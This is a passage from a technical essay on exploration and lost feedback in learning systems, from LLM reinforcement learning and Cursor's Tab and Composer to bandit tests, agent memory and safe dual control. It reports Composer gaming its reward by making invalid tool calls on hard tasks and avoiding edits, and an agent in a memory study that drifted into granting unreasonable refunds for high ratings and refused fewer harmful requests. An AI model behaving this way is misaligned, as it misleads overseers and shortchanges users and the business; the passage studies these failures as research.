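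A language model with falling entropy is more like a greedy learner, which keeps choosing one option because it has stopped trying the others, than a cautious controller, which turns off because it is uncertain. The model narrows as it becomes confident. As with turn-off, though, less variety leads to less learning, and the learner needs information from outside its current behaviour.

### What models can learn from each other

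Another model can supply such information. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) explicitly applies persistent excitation to groups of language models that train at the same time. It compares sharing scores, sharing all attempts, and sharing only a correct attempt when another model has none.

Sharing scores improves the estimate of how good each model's attempts are. For example, if a model fails at a problem that its peers solve, its attempts score below the group's average, and training makes them less likely. But each model's update still contains only its own attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that two groups of peers with the same scores but different solutions would produce the same update. Drawing on control theory, they compare sharing scores to reducing the noise in an experiment without exciting any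 new direction.

The chance that a model finds at least one right answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

and its peers' scores do not enter the formula. With p = 1 per cent and eight attempts, the chance is 7.7 per cent. If the model never tries the right approach, it is zero, however many scores it receives.

Sharing a correct attempt changes this, because the model can train on a solution it did not find. The algorithm shares one only when all of the model's own attempts fail and a peer succeeds. If the peer solves the problem 30 per cent of the time, this happens in 87 per cent of groups of eight, but in only 0.4 per cent once the model itself succeeds half the time, so the model gets less help as it learns. Liu and colleagues liken the peer's solution to an outside reference signal, which can make a plant identifiable even while feedback is running.

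The experiments compared all three methods on mathematics problems, using two models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Sharing correct attempts did at least as well as separate training at almost every checkpoint, reached the same final accuracy sooner, and kept entropy about the same or slightly higher. Sharing scores was stable and stayed close to separate training. Sharing all attempts lowered average accuracy, mainly by hurting the weaker model, because many of the attempts were unlike anything it would have written. More varied data can therefore harm a learner that can't use it properly. Each curve comes from a single run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

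Liu and colleagues also point out that the comparison with control theory is imperfect, because an engineer identifying a plant studies a fixed object, while these models build a policy that changes as they learn. The argument about missing information doesn't depend on that difference. Missing information also limits what sharing can achieve, since sharing can't reveal a solution that no model in the group tries. Adding a model with different training is therefore more likely to help than adding another copy of an existing one.

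## Can a deployed agent stop collecting the evidence that would correct it?

A deployed agent gets feedback only on what it does, so if it stops doing something, it also stops getting feedback on whether stopping is still right. The seller who settled on a wrong price had this problem, and an AI agent that learns from its users or its own notes could have it too. The published evidence doesn't show a commercial agent permanently stuck in this way. But two products from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, show how it could happen, and experiments on memory and exploration show that agents with fixed weights are also at risk.

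### Suggestions that nobody sees

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

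They illustrate the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns most by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

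The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. Users were therefore interrupted less often but accepted about the same number of suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If the old accept rate was 30 per cent, for example, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would have made 79 suggestions instead, of which users would have accepted 30 and rejected 49.

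Showing nothing earns 0 whether or not the user would have accepted a suggestion, so it produces no label. Suppose programmers working with a certain library accept 20 per cent of suggestions. Each suggestion loses 0.05 on average, and the model rightly learns to show nothing for them. If their habits later changed so that they would accept 40 per cent, each suggestion would earn 0.15 on average. A model that never makes one would miss this reward each time, and its data would look the same as before. This is an inference from the reward, and Jackson and colleagues do not report that it has happened.

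The obvious protection is to show a suggestion in a small share of these cases anyway. About 100 labels are enough to tell an accept rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent with fair confidence. If the situation comes up 1,000 times a day, the costs are:

| Share of cases shown | Daily cost while acceptance is 20% | Days to collect 100 labels | Reward forfeited in those days if acceptance is 40% |
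|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never | About 150 a day, without end |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10 | About 1,500 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 3.3 | About 500 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | About 140 |

At 1 per cent, the forced suggestions reduce reward by half a unit a day, so one day of the recovered reward offsets 300 days of them. If a change like this came once a year, the total yearly loss would be about 1,700 units at 1 per cent, 1,000 at 3 per cent and 2,000 at 10 per cent. Rare situations are harder to cover. If one comes up only ten times a day, showing 1 per cent of cases takes almost three years to produce 100 labels.

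### What might keep the labels coming

Tab already has some protection, because its training method samples the model's actions at random. Unless the probability of showing a suggestion is exactly zero, the model occasionally shows one. The trouble is that learning slows as this probability falls. Let q be the probability of showing a suggestion. The expected reward is q(p − 0.25), and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of showing one is

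q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

When p is 40 per cent, this is 0.0375 if q is one half but only 0.00015 if q is one in a thousand. The pressure to start showing suggestions again is then 250 times weaker, although each suggestion is just as beneficial.

Labels collected when the model made more suggestions can't easily replace the missing ones, because Tab's training, like PPO, needs actions sampled from the current model.

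Generalisation may help more. The model uses the same weights in every situation, so if programmers become more receptive in many places, labels from places where Tab still makes suggestions will also raise the probability elsewhere. This doesn't help with a change confined to the library where the model shows nothing. For that case, Cursor could have the model make a hidden prediction and compare it with what the programmer types next. This wouldn't interrupt users, but the comparison would be imperfect because people sometimes accept code they wouldn't have written.

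Testing the model on saved editing sessions before release is another safeguard. These tests would reveal a model that shows nothing where a good suggestion was available, if the sessions included such situations and were recent enough to reflect users' current habits. The accept rate alone would not reveal this, because it covers only the suggestions that users saw.

### Composer's missing edits

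Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can edit files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn their reactions into rewards, update the weights and test the result for regressions before release. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

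Training also went wrong in two ways. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never brought a negative reward. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 20 per cent success rate. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average is 0.1. If the model makes invalid calls on all the hard tasks, those examples are discarded and the average rises to 0.8, although users with hard tasks get nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

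The other failure was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Asking is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

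Composer avoided edits because it had the wrong objective. This differs from turn-off, in which a cautious controller has the right objective but too little information, and acts so little that it stops learning. Better data would make that controller act again, whereas more feedback under the same reward would have kept favouring questions in Composer. The effect on the data was probably similar, since users can't judge an edit that the agent doesn't make. Forcing Composer to make a few edits would have supplied labels without removing the reason to avoid editing.

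Cursor's staff could also notice a problem more easily in Composer than in Tab. Composer's editing rate fell across the whole product, but if Tab wrongly stopped making suggestions for one uncommon library, its overall suggestion rate would barely move.

### Measuring the value of exploration

The case for forced suggestions assumes that the information they provide outweighs their drawbacks, which is hard to check in a real product. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Google researchers Su, Wang and colleagues tried to measure this on a short-form video platform with billions of users. They explain that a recommender learns only from the videos it shows, so new and obscure videos can remain undiscovered however good they are.

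An ordinary A/B test assigns users at random to the old system or the new one, but both systems draw on the same videos. Suppose the new system shows its users 1,000 unknown videos and 50 turn out to be excellent. The old system can then recommend those 50 too. The test measures the harm from the 950 poor recommendations in only one group, while both groups benefit from the discovery.

To prevent this, Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users. Each group of users saw only its own group of videos, in proportion to its size, so 5 per cent of users would see 5 per cent of the videos. One system ranked videos as usual, while the other reserved some slots for new and little-watched ones. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it lost access to the reserved slots, and the results included only its interactions after that point.

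| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. To test whether the larger selection mattered to users, the researchers ran a separate four-week experiment in which they hid a random share of videos from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The loss also increased roughly linearly with the share of videos removed.

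These results are good evidence that exploration has long-term value, but the argument combines two experiments. One shows that exploration increases the number of successful videos, and the other shows that users are less satisfied when fewer videos are available. Adding newly discovered videos might help less than removing random ones hurts, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could level off.

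They also tested a more selective way to explore, which draws each video's score at random around its predicted value. The variance of the draw is

σ²·φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

where φ is a list of features describing the user and the video. Σ adds up φφᵀ over past recommendations, so apart from a small constant it is the same information matrix that measures excitation in an adaptive controller. With their setting of σ² = 10, a direction with 1,000 units of past information gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with 10 units gives a standard deviation of 1. If the model predicts that a user has a 20 per cent chance of finishing a video, a draw one standard deviation above the prediction raises the score to about 22 per cent in the familiar direction and 40 per cent in the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar video therefore has a better chance of reaching viewers.

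In a six-week live test, this method raised positive interactions with new videos by between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. The researchers split only the users into groups, so the result probably leaves out some of the benefit from finding good videos.

### Do language models explore enough?

Many agents learn in context, which means they use a record of what they have tried to choose the next action, without changing their weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents need both a memory for fast adaptation and occasional weight updates for lasting skills. Fixed weights can't drift as a reinforcement learner's can, but the agent still decides which experiences enter its record.

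In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested this with bandit problems. In the main one, the model chose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60 per cent of its 500-round runs, much as a greedy learner does. A model that abandons the best button near the start of a run gets about 100 fewer payouts than one that always chooses it.

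In experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, only one combination of model and prompt explored well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average payout in place of the raw history. The same combination failed when given the raw history instead of the table, which suggests that part of the problem was keeping track of the data.

Later work found ways to improve exploration by language models. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models could pick the best option from past data on small problems but did worse on moderately sized ones. They were much more useful for narrowing a huge range of actions to a short list of promising ones, which an ordinary bandit algorithm could then test. The literature review in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) adds that fine-tuning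 and explicit algorithms improve exploration, and that having a model carry out a classical exploration algorithm can work much better than just prompting it to explore.

Recent models handle simple bandits better, but words can still mislead them. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the labels. In a misleading version, the option labelled "Highest" paid the least. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. These are the results when the task was to recommend clothes:

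| Model | Random labels | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

A standard bandit algorithm, which ignores the labels, scored 0.15. Gemini mostly matched it and failed seriously only once, when the labels were plausible descriptions and the options that would usually be better had lower rewards. OLMo's score of 1.00 means it chose the worst option every time. The rewards had no noise, so trying each option once would have been enough to find the best.

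The models also explored much more when the experimenters subtracted 100 from every reward, which made all the rewards negative but left the differences between them unchanged. Apparently, a positive reward was enough to make the models stop exploring. Each condition had only ten runs, so the large differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the small ones.

Telling the models to explore and warning them about the labels made them try more options. This usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and increased it when they were helpful. A developer who tests an agent only in settings where its assumptions hold could therefore conclude that exploration is a waste.

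### Staying close to the record

Instructions to explore may not help when there are thousands of options. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets of real results in chemistry and biology. One dataset had 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions, and the model could test five in each of ten rounds.

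The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of cases, yet their choices stayed close to combinations they had already tested. How strongly they stated the intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their chosen combinations were. Explicitly instructing them to explore changed none of the measures. A model with three labelled options can follow such an instruction just by picking an untried label, but with 1,728 combinations it has to work out where it is most uncertain. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models could not do this.

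They then gave the models a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate, which moved the models' choices about halfway towards those of algorithms that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the raw history from the prompt, so that the models learned about past results only through the tool, their choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard randomised algorithm. The raw history was therefore part of the reason the models had explored less.

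However, more exploration did not reliably improve results. Removing the history had mixed effects on performance, and seven data sets were too few to tell when it helped. Staying close to known results may work well when the best combinations resemble one another. Averaged across all the data sets, no version of the models beat the best statistical method.

A longer record can also make an agent faster without making its final results much better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and another started fresh each time. On a scale of 0 to 100, the copies that kept their records led by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the end.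 Much of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner.

Four of the five agents produced fewer working candidates when they kept their record. Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, while the others finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better. In a separate test with written lessons from earlier problems, some very specific lessons led Sonnet to settle on a weaker type of model. The agents may have produced fewer candidates because experience narrowed their search, or because they wasted fewer attempts. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so the evidence for narrowing is suggestive at best.

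### When memory preserves a mistake

An agent that acts on a wrong note may never take the action that would show the note is wrong. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent kept going the wrong way because of an incorrect note about a location, until a separate review of its memory caught the mistake. Storing the right note isn't always enough either, because the agent may not load it. Another agent had stored the correct rule for each recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before seeing a task, and the right rule was among them on just 40 of 154 occasions.

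In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often kept early wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In one task, agents answer 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent units, and the database changes halfway through. Feedback may not show which belief is wrong. If an agent calculates a total price from the wrong table and in the wrong unit, the feedback "incorrect" doesn't distinguish the two errors, and correcting only one still gives a wrong answer. The agent has to check each belief separately, as an engineer has to change the gain to separate a from b.

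The benchmark measures gain as the share of possible improvement that an agent achieves by keeping its experience. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt had the highest gain, 25.4 per cent. The same model keeping its own notes achieved 18.2 per cent. Summarising experience can discard details that matter later, so dedicated memory systems are not necessarily better than a plain record.

Memory can make an agent worse. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL*, compared task sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier work with ordinary sequences that lacked this guarantee. On the ordinary sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes hurt performance. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found a similar problem in code repair, where a lesson from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. Over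 27 randomly ordered sequences, keeping a separate memory for each kind of task scored 0.055 higher than never updating the memory and 0.063 higher than using a single shared memory, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

### One refund and a high rating

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents become less safe as they learn, a change they call misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of harmful requests, down from 99.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

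Another experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent stored each conversation along with the customer's rating, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

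A new and misleading example started this failure. It resembles a burst because it came suddenly after a long good period, but a burst starts from a lack of information. The customers' ratings could not correct the failure because they left out the cost to the company. The change may also have cut off useful evidence, because an agent that grants every refund cannot observe which customers would have accepted a polite refusal. With ten test queries, each accounts for ten percentage points, so the result shows that an abrupt change can happen but not how often.

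Telling agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently helped in part. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. In a larger set of prepared cases, where past ratings or outcomes favoured a harmful shortcut, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, compared with zero without any memory.

Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on coding problems it had generated, and tested its safety every ten steps. Safety declined steadily, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One plausible reason, which the experiment doesn't isolate, is that such data contain few chances to refuse, so examples of refusal become rare in training, as examples of danger do in a game agent's replay buffer.

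An agent that reuses a tool can carry an untested assumption from one task to another. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it on a riskier one, such as unpacking an ordinary archive and then one that might be malicious. Success on the ordinary archive showed only that the tool worked on archives of that kind. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases.

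### Asking where an answer would help

An expert can supply evidence that an agent's own attempts don't. In *SynAct*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) separate slips, which retrying may fix, from gaps in knowledge, which it can't. Since an expert's time is limited, they look for the decisions where a correction is most likely to change the outcome.

Their method runs the agent eight times on the same task and finds points where different runs took different actions in the same situation. It then calculates the mutual information between the action and the final result, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Suppose two runs take one action and all end in state X, while six take another action and all end in state Y. The mutual information is

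−0.25·log₂(0.25) − 0.75·log₂(0.75) = 0.81 bits

If both actions lead to the same state, it is zero, and correcting that decision probably wouldn't matter.

By comparing results, the method can identify which decision matters even when all the results are wrong. It learns which action is right from the expert's corrections, which it turns into a short rule for later tasks. GRPO looks only at success, so it learns nothing from eight failures.

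With a stronger model in the role of the expert, the method improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of agent and benchmark, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. One well-placed correction also helped more than seven extra attempts without a correction. To limit the harm from a bad rule, the agent first tries each task without the rule and applies it only if that attempt fails in the way the rule describes.

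The method still depends on variety in the agent's behaviour. It considers an action only if at least two of the eight runs take it. An action that the agent takes half the time has a 96 per cent chance of passing this test, but one that it takes a tenth of the time has only a 19 per cent chance. If the agent makes the same mistake in every run, the method has nothing to compare at that decision and won't send it to the expert.

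## Can an agent explore without causing the harm it is meant to avoid?

An agent can explore safely only if some test reveals a danger without triggering it. For plants P and Q, a small increase in gain is such a test, but a large increase would make Q unstable. In some other systems, every informative action is dangerous because it uses up the margin that keeps the system safe.

### Evidence before commitment

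*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies a controller that starts with several plausible models. The controller can change its behaviour as data arrive, but it must keep the chance of any safety violation during the whole run below a set limit, whichever model is true. Saligrama measures the controller's regret against an equally safe controller that knows the true model from the start.

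The central idea is commitment, the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if a rival model is correct. A pilot commits by flying past the last point from which there is enough fuel to turn back. If the destination airport might be closed, the pilot has to find out before that point. Saligrama calls the evidence available by then precommitment information. It is measured in nats, and each nat typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7.

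For example, a controller runs a device with limited thermal headroom d. In each of 1,000 rounds it sends a command u between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u and uses up some headroom:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

A healthy device has θ = 0 and never heats up. A worn device has θ = 1, and it fails if the headroom falls below zero. The headroom starts at 8. The controller can't observe it directly, but after each command it receives the reading

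y(t) = θ·u(t) + noise

where the noise has variance 1.

If the device is known to be healthy, the controller uses full power throughout and earns 1,000. Otherwise, it must keep the sum of u² at or below 8 until it has ruled out wear. If it never rules out wear, its best plan is to spread the 8 units evenly, with a command of about 0.089 in every round, which earns about 89.

On a healthy device, a command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence against wear. The squares add up to at most 8 before commitment, so the controller can safely gather at most 4 nats. Saligrama sets the permitted risk at 1/T², here one in a million, and proves that the regret is at least about

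911·(½·e^(−I) − 0.000001)

where I is the precommitment information and 911 is the difference between the two rewards. This lower bound disappears only when I reaches about 13.1 nats.

At 4 nats the formula guarantees a regret of only about 8, but it simplifies a much stronger result. Let c be the chance that the controller commits if the device is healthy, and η the chance that it commits if the device is worn. The evidence limits how far apart these can be:

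c·ln(c/η) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/(1 − η)) ≤ I

If η is one in a million and I is 4, c is at most 34 per cent. The controller therefore stays at the cautious level at least 66 per cent of the time on a healthy device, and its regret is at least about 605.

That limit applies to any sensor that provides 4 nats. A direct calculation for this particular sensor gives a stricter limit. Using the whole budget separates the two devices by √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations of the noise. To keep the chance of judging a worn device safe to one in a million, the controller needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average for a worn device. A healthy device exceeds that threshold less than 3 per cent of the time.

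### Why waiting doesn't help

A command of zero produces a reading of pure noise, so a controller that waits learns nothing. Using smaller commands doesn't help either, because a thousand commands of 0.089 use the same headroom and provide the same evidence as eight commands of 1. A longer run makes the problem worse under Saligrama's risk limit, because the available evidence stays at 4 nats while the amount required grows. Over a million rounds, the lower bound disappears only when the evidence reaches about 26.9 nats.

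The timing of the evidence matters too. A controller that uses up its budget in the first eight rounds learns as much as it can early, but earns only 8 if it then has to stop. Even with a 3 per cent chance of earning nearly 1,000 more, it averages about 35, less than the 89 it would earn by never exploring.

Mild wear is harder to rule out than severe wear. With θ = 0.1, the device tolerates ten times as much use, but the controller can gather only 0.4 nats of information before committing. Saligrama shows that if the wear can take any value down to zero, the worst-case regret over a long run is at least about half the maximum reward.

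Changing the device or its sensor can solve this problem, but a better estimator can't. If the headroom recovered by 0.1 a round, the controller could gather 13.8 nats in about 200 rounds. That is enough for a controller that commits when the data favour a healthy device by a million to one. A sensor that read the remaining headroom would also make waiting useful. After one command at full power, the headroom would be 7 on a worn device and 8 on a healthy one. With the same noise, each later reading would add half a nat without another command, so 28 readings would be enough.

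Limited evidence can still rule out some dangers. Saligrama simulates a system with a fault in one of eight places and gives the controller 36 rounds to look for it. Afterwards the controller has to guard every place it hasn't ruled out, which slows it down. It earns an average of 0.157 a round if it guards all eight places, 0.389 if it guards only the remaining ones, and 1 if it knows the right place. The controller found the exact place in only about a tenth of the runs, but it usually ruled out some places.

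### When the safe action is informative

Another of Saligrama's examples, braking, is the opposite case. A vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance D, and its reward is its starting speed v. Full braking stops it within v²/(2θ), where θ is the unknown strength of the brakes, so the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ). Each stop provides a noisy measurement of θ.

The controller keeps a range that is very likely to contain θ and chooses its speed as if θ were at the lower end. Saligrama simulates this with D = 1, a true θ of 1, a known range of 0.5 to 1.5 and measurement noise of 0.3. The permitted risk is one in 25 million over 5,000 stops. Typical values are:

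| Stops so far | Brake strength assumed | Starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| Brakes known exactly | 1.00 | 1.41 |

After t stops, the loss per stop is about √((log T)/t), which adds up to about √(T log T) over T stops. A controller that always assumed the weakest brakes would lose 0.41 at every stop, or about 2,070 over 5,000 stops.

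Certainty equivalence is unsafe here because the controller's estimate is too high half the time, and any overestimate sends the vehicle into the wall. More data makes the collisions gentler but no less likely. By the eleventh approach, the chance of at least one collision is 82 per cent. The controller that used the lower end of its range had no collisions in 20,000 simulated runs.

The vehicle can learn safely because braking doesn't use anything up. But real brakes overheat and wear, which could bring back the headroom problem. Saligrama's guarantee assumes that tests leave θ unchanged, that the vehicle can always return to the start, and that assuming a lower θ is always more cautious.

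### Checking a detour before flying it

Few robots have a test as convenient as braking, so they have to check each proposed experiment. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, build this check into a planner, which repeats six steps:

1. Compute a backup route to the goal that stays safe for every parameter value consistent with the data and every disturbance up to a known limit.
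2. For several time spans, compute a detour that would reveal a lot about the unknown parameters and then rejoin the backup route.
3. Calculate how far the robot could stray from each detour, and discard the detour if it might enter an unsafe area.
4. Discard any detour that would push the planned cost of the mission over its budget.
5. Follow the remaining detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, giving preference to shorter ones. If none remains, follow the backup route.
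6. Rule out the parameter values that contradict the new measurements, and start again.

The prediction in step 5 depends on the disturbance limit. If a disturbance can change a measurement by at most w, two parameter values can both fit the measurement only if their predictions differ by at most 2w. For an aircraft, the predicted drag is half the drag coefficient times the square of the speed. With w = 0.1, a measurement at speed 1 therefore narrows the coefficient to a range at most 0.4 wide, and a measurement at speed 2 narrows it to a range at most 0.1 wide. The faster detour is more informative, but it usually needs more room.

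Naveed and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated four-rotor drone. With one unknown drag coefficient, the planner reduced uncertainty about the coefficient by 88 per cent, and the mission's cost function was 82.5 per cent of its value when the drone followed a backup route without learning. With two unknown coefficients, the cost function was 81.3 per cent of that value, but uncertainty about one coefficient fell by only 34 per cent. In the drone's narrow corridor, the planner had to reject many detours because it checked their safety only after designing them.

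These comparisons don't show whether the detours were necessary, since a drone also learns from ordinary flight. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, tested this with a revised planner, Dual-gatekeeper. Its budget limits the predicted extra cost of exploration instead of the cost of the whole mission. They compared it with a drone that learned only from its ordinary route and one whose planner always gave a fixed weight to information. The costs are percentages of the cost without learning:

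| Scenario | Learning from the ordinary route | Fixed weight on information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |

In the last two scenarios, ordinary flight provided almost all the benefit. Of the three learning methods, the fixed weight gave the most accurate drag estimate but the highest cost in all three scenarios. Dual-gatekeeper used little of its exploration budget, and none in the first scenario, because it predicted its detours would cost no more than the backup.

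The safety guarantee holds only if the state is perfectly observed, the form of the equations is known, the parameter is constant and within a known range, disturbances are limited, and a safe backup is available from the start. In car racing, no backup is safe by construction, so Naveed and colleagues check each plan by simulating it with randomly drawn tyre friction and disturbances. This guarantees safety only with some probability under the assumed distribution, so the guarantee may not apply to a wet patch that the distribution leaves out.

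A gatekeeper can't overcome the limit in the headroom example. It would correctly reject every plan that used more than 8 units, and would almost never learn that a healthy device was healthy.

### Exploring only while it could pay

A controller can also avoid unnecessary exploration by checking whether its remaining uncertainty affects the cost. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that computes two plans at each decision. The pessimistic plan has to satisfy the safety limits under all plausible predictions, while the optimistic plan may use the most favourable one. If the pessimistic plan costs much more than the optimistic one, better knowledge might save money, so the controller explores.

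While exploring, the agent looks for states where its predictions are uncertain by more than a tolerance ε, but it keeps to the pessimistic safety limits. It stops exploring and pursues its goal when the difference in cost between the two plans falls to 2LεH, where H is the number of steps it plans ahead and L is the most that the cost of one step can change per unit change in output. If L = 1, ε = 0.1 and H = 24, exploration stops once the costs differ by 4.8 or less. The agent explores again if a new goal takes the system somewhere unfamiliar.

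The researchers prove that, with high probability, each exploration phase ends after a finite number of rounds and the system stays safe throughout. The final plan costs at most the threshold more than the best plan under slightly tighter limits. They simulated one day in a district heating network, where the controller could heat the water in advance when electricity was cheap:

| Controller | Cost for the day |
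|---|---|
| Constant supply temperature | €7,458.89 |
| Learning controller | €7,207.62 |
| Controller with the correct model | €7,199.90 |

The learning controller stopped exploring at about 4 a.m. and achieved 97 per cent of the possible saving. This was a fairly easy test, because the controller only had to learn the output layer of its neural network. The method also needs a set of states in which the system can always remain safely.

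Both this method and the gatekeepers can become unsafe if the system changes after they have learned it. The heating controller's limits on its predictions can only tighten, and the gatekeepers never restore a parameter value they have ruled out.

### Simulation, approval and reversible trials

An agent can make fatal mistakes in a simulator without causing real harm, but it learns only what the simulator contains. Even if engineers simulated both the healthy and the worn device perfectly, and the controller practised on each for years, it still wouldn't know which one it was running. Practice could help it choose the most informative commands, but it couldn't raise the 4 nats. Similarly, the quadrotor simulations above used the same drag equation as the planner, so they couldn't reveal an error in that equation.

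Human approval helps if the person has evidence that the agent lacks. An engineer who sees only the same sensor readings can't get more than 4 nats of evidence, but someone who opens the device might. Suppose an inspection misses wear one time in 100 and never reports wear in a healthy device. A clean result then provides 4.6 nats, and three independent clean results provide the 13.8 that the controller needs. Three inspections by someone who always overlooks the same part provide little more evidence than one. The person also has to recognize the danger in advance. The Blocker, which imitated a human overseer, failed in Road Runner when the agent found a way to die that was unfamiliar.

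Reversible trials are safer still, if the agent can tell which ones are reversible. The algorithm in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts with at least one control known to be safe and one known to let the system reset. It uses repeated trials to estimate how likely each other control is to keep the system safe and to leave it where a reset is possible. It then subtracts a margin of error from each estimate and tries the most uncertain control that still meets both requirements. If safety must be at least 95 per cent likely, a control estimated at 99 per cent meets the safety requirement with a margin of 2 points, but not with a margin of 5.

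This gradually expands the set of controls known to be safe, as long as similar controls have similar effects. The algorithm requires a rough estimate of how smooth the system is, and if that estimate is too high, the next control it tries could be much more dangerous than similar ones. Resets can also become impossible, as in Brogat-Motte and colleagues' example of a chemical reactor that operators can reset only before an irreversible reaction begins.

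Their limit applies to each moment of a trial separately. If 5 per cent of runs are unsafe at each moment, but different runs fail at different moments, far more than 5 per cent can fail at some point. Saligrama's limit is stricter because it covers the whole run. Risk also adds up over trials, and even an overall risk of 5 per cent per trial means about five failures in 100 trials.

### Must a thorough explorer fall into a trap?

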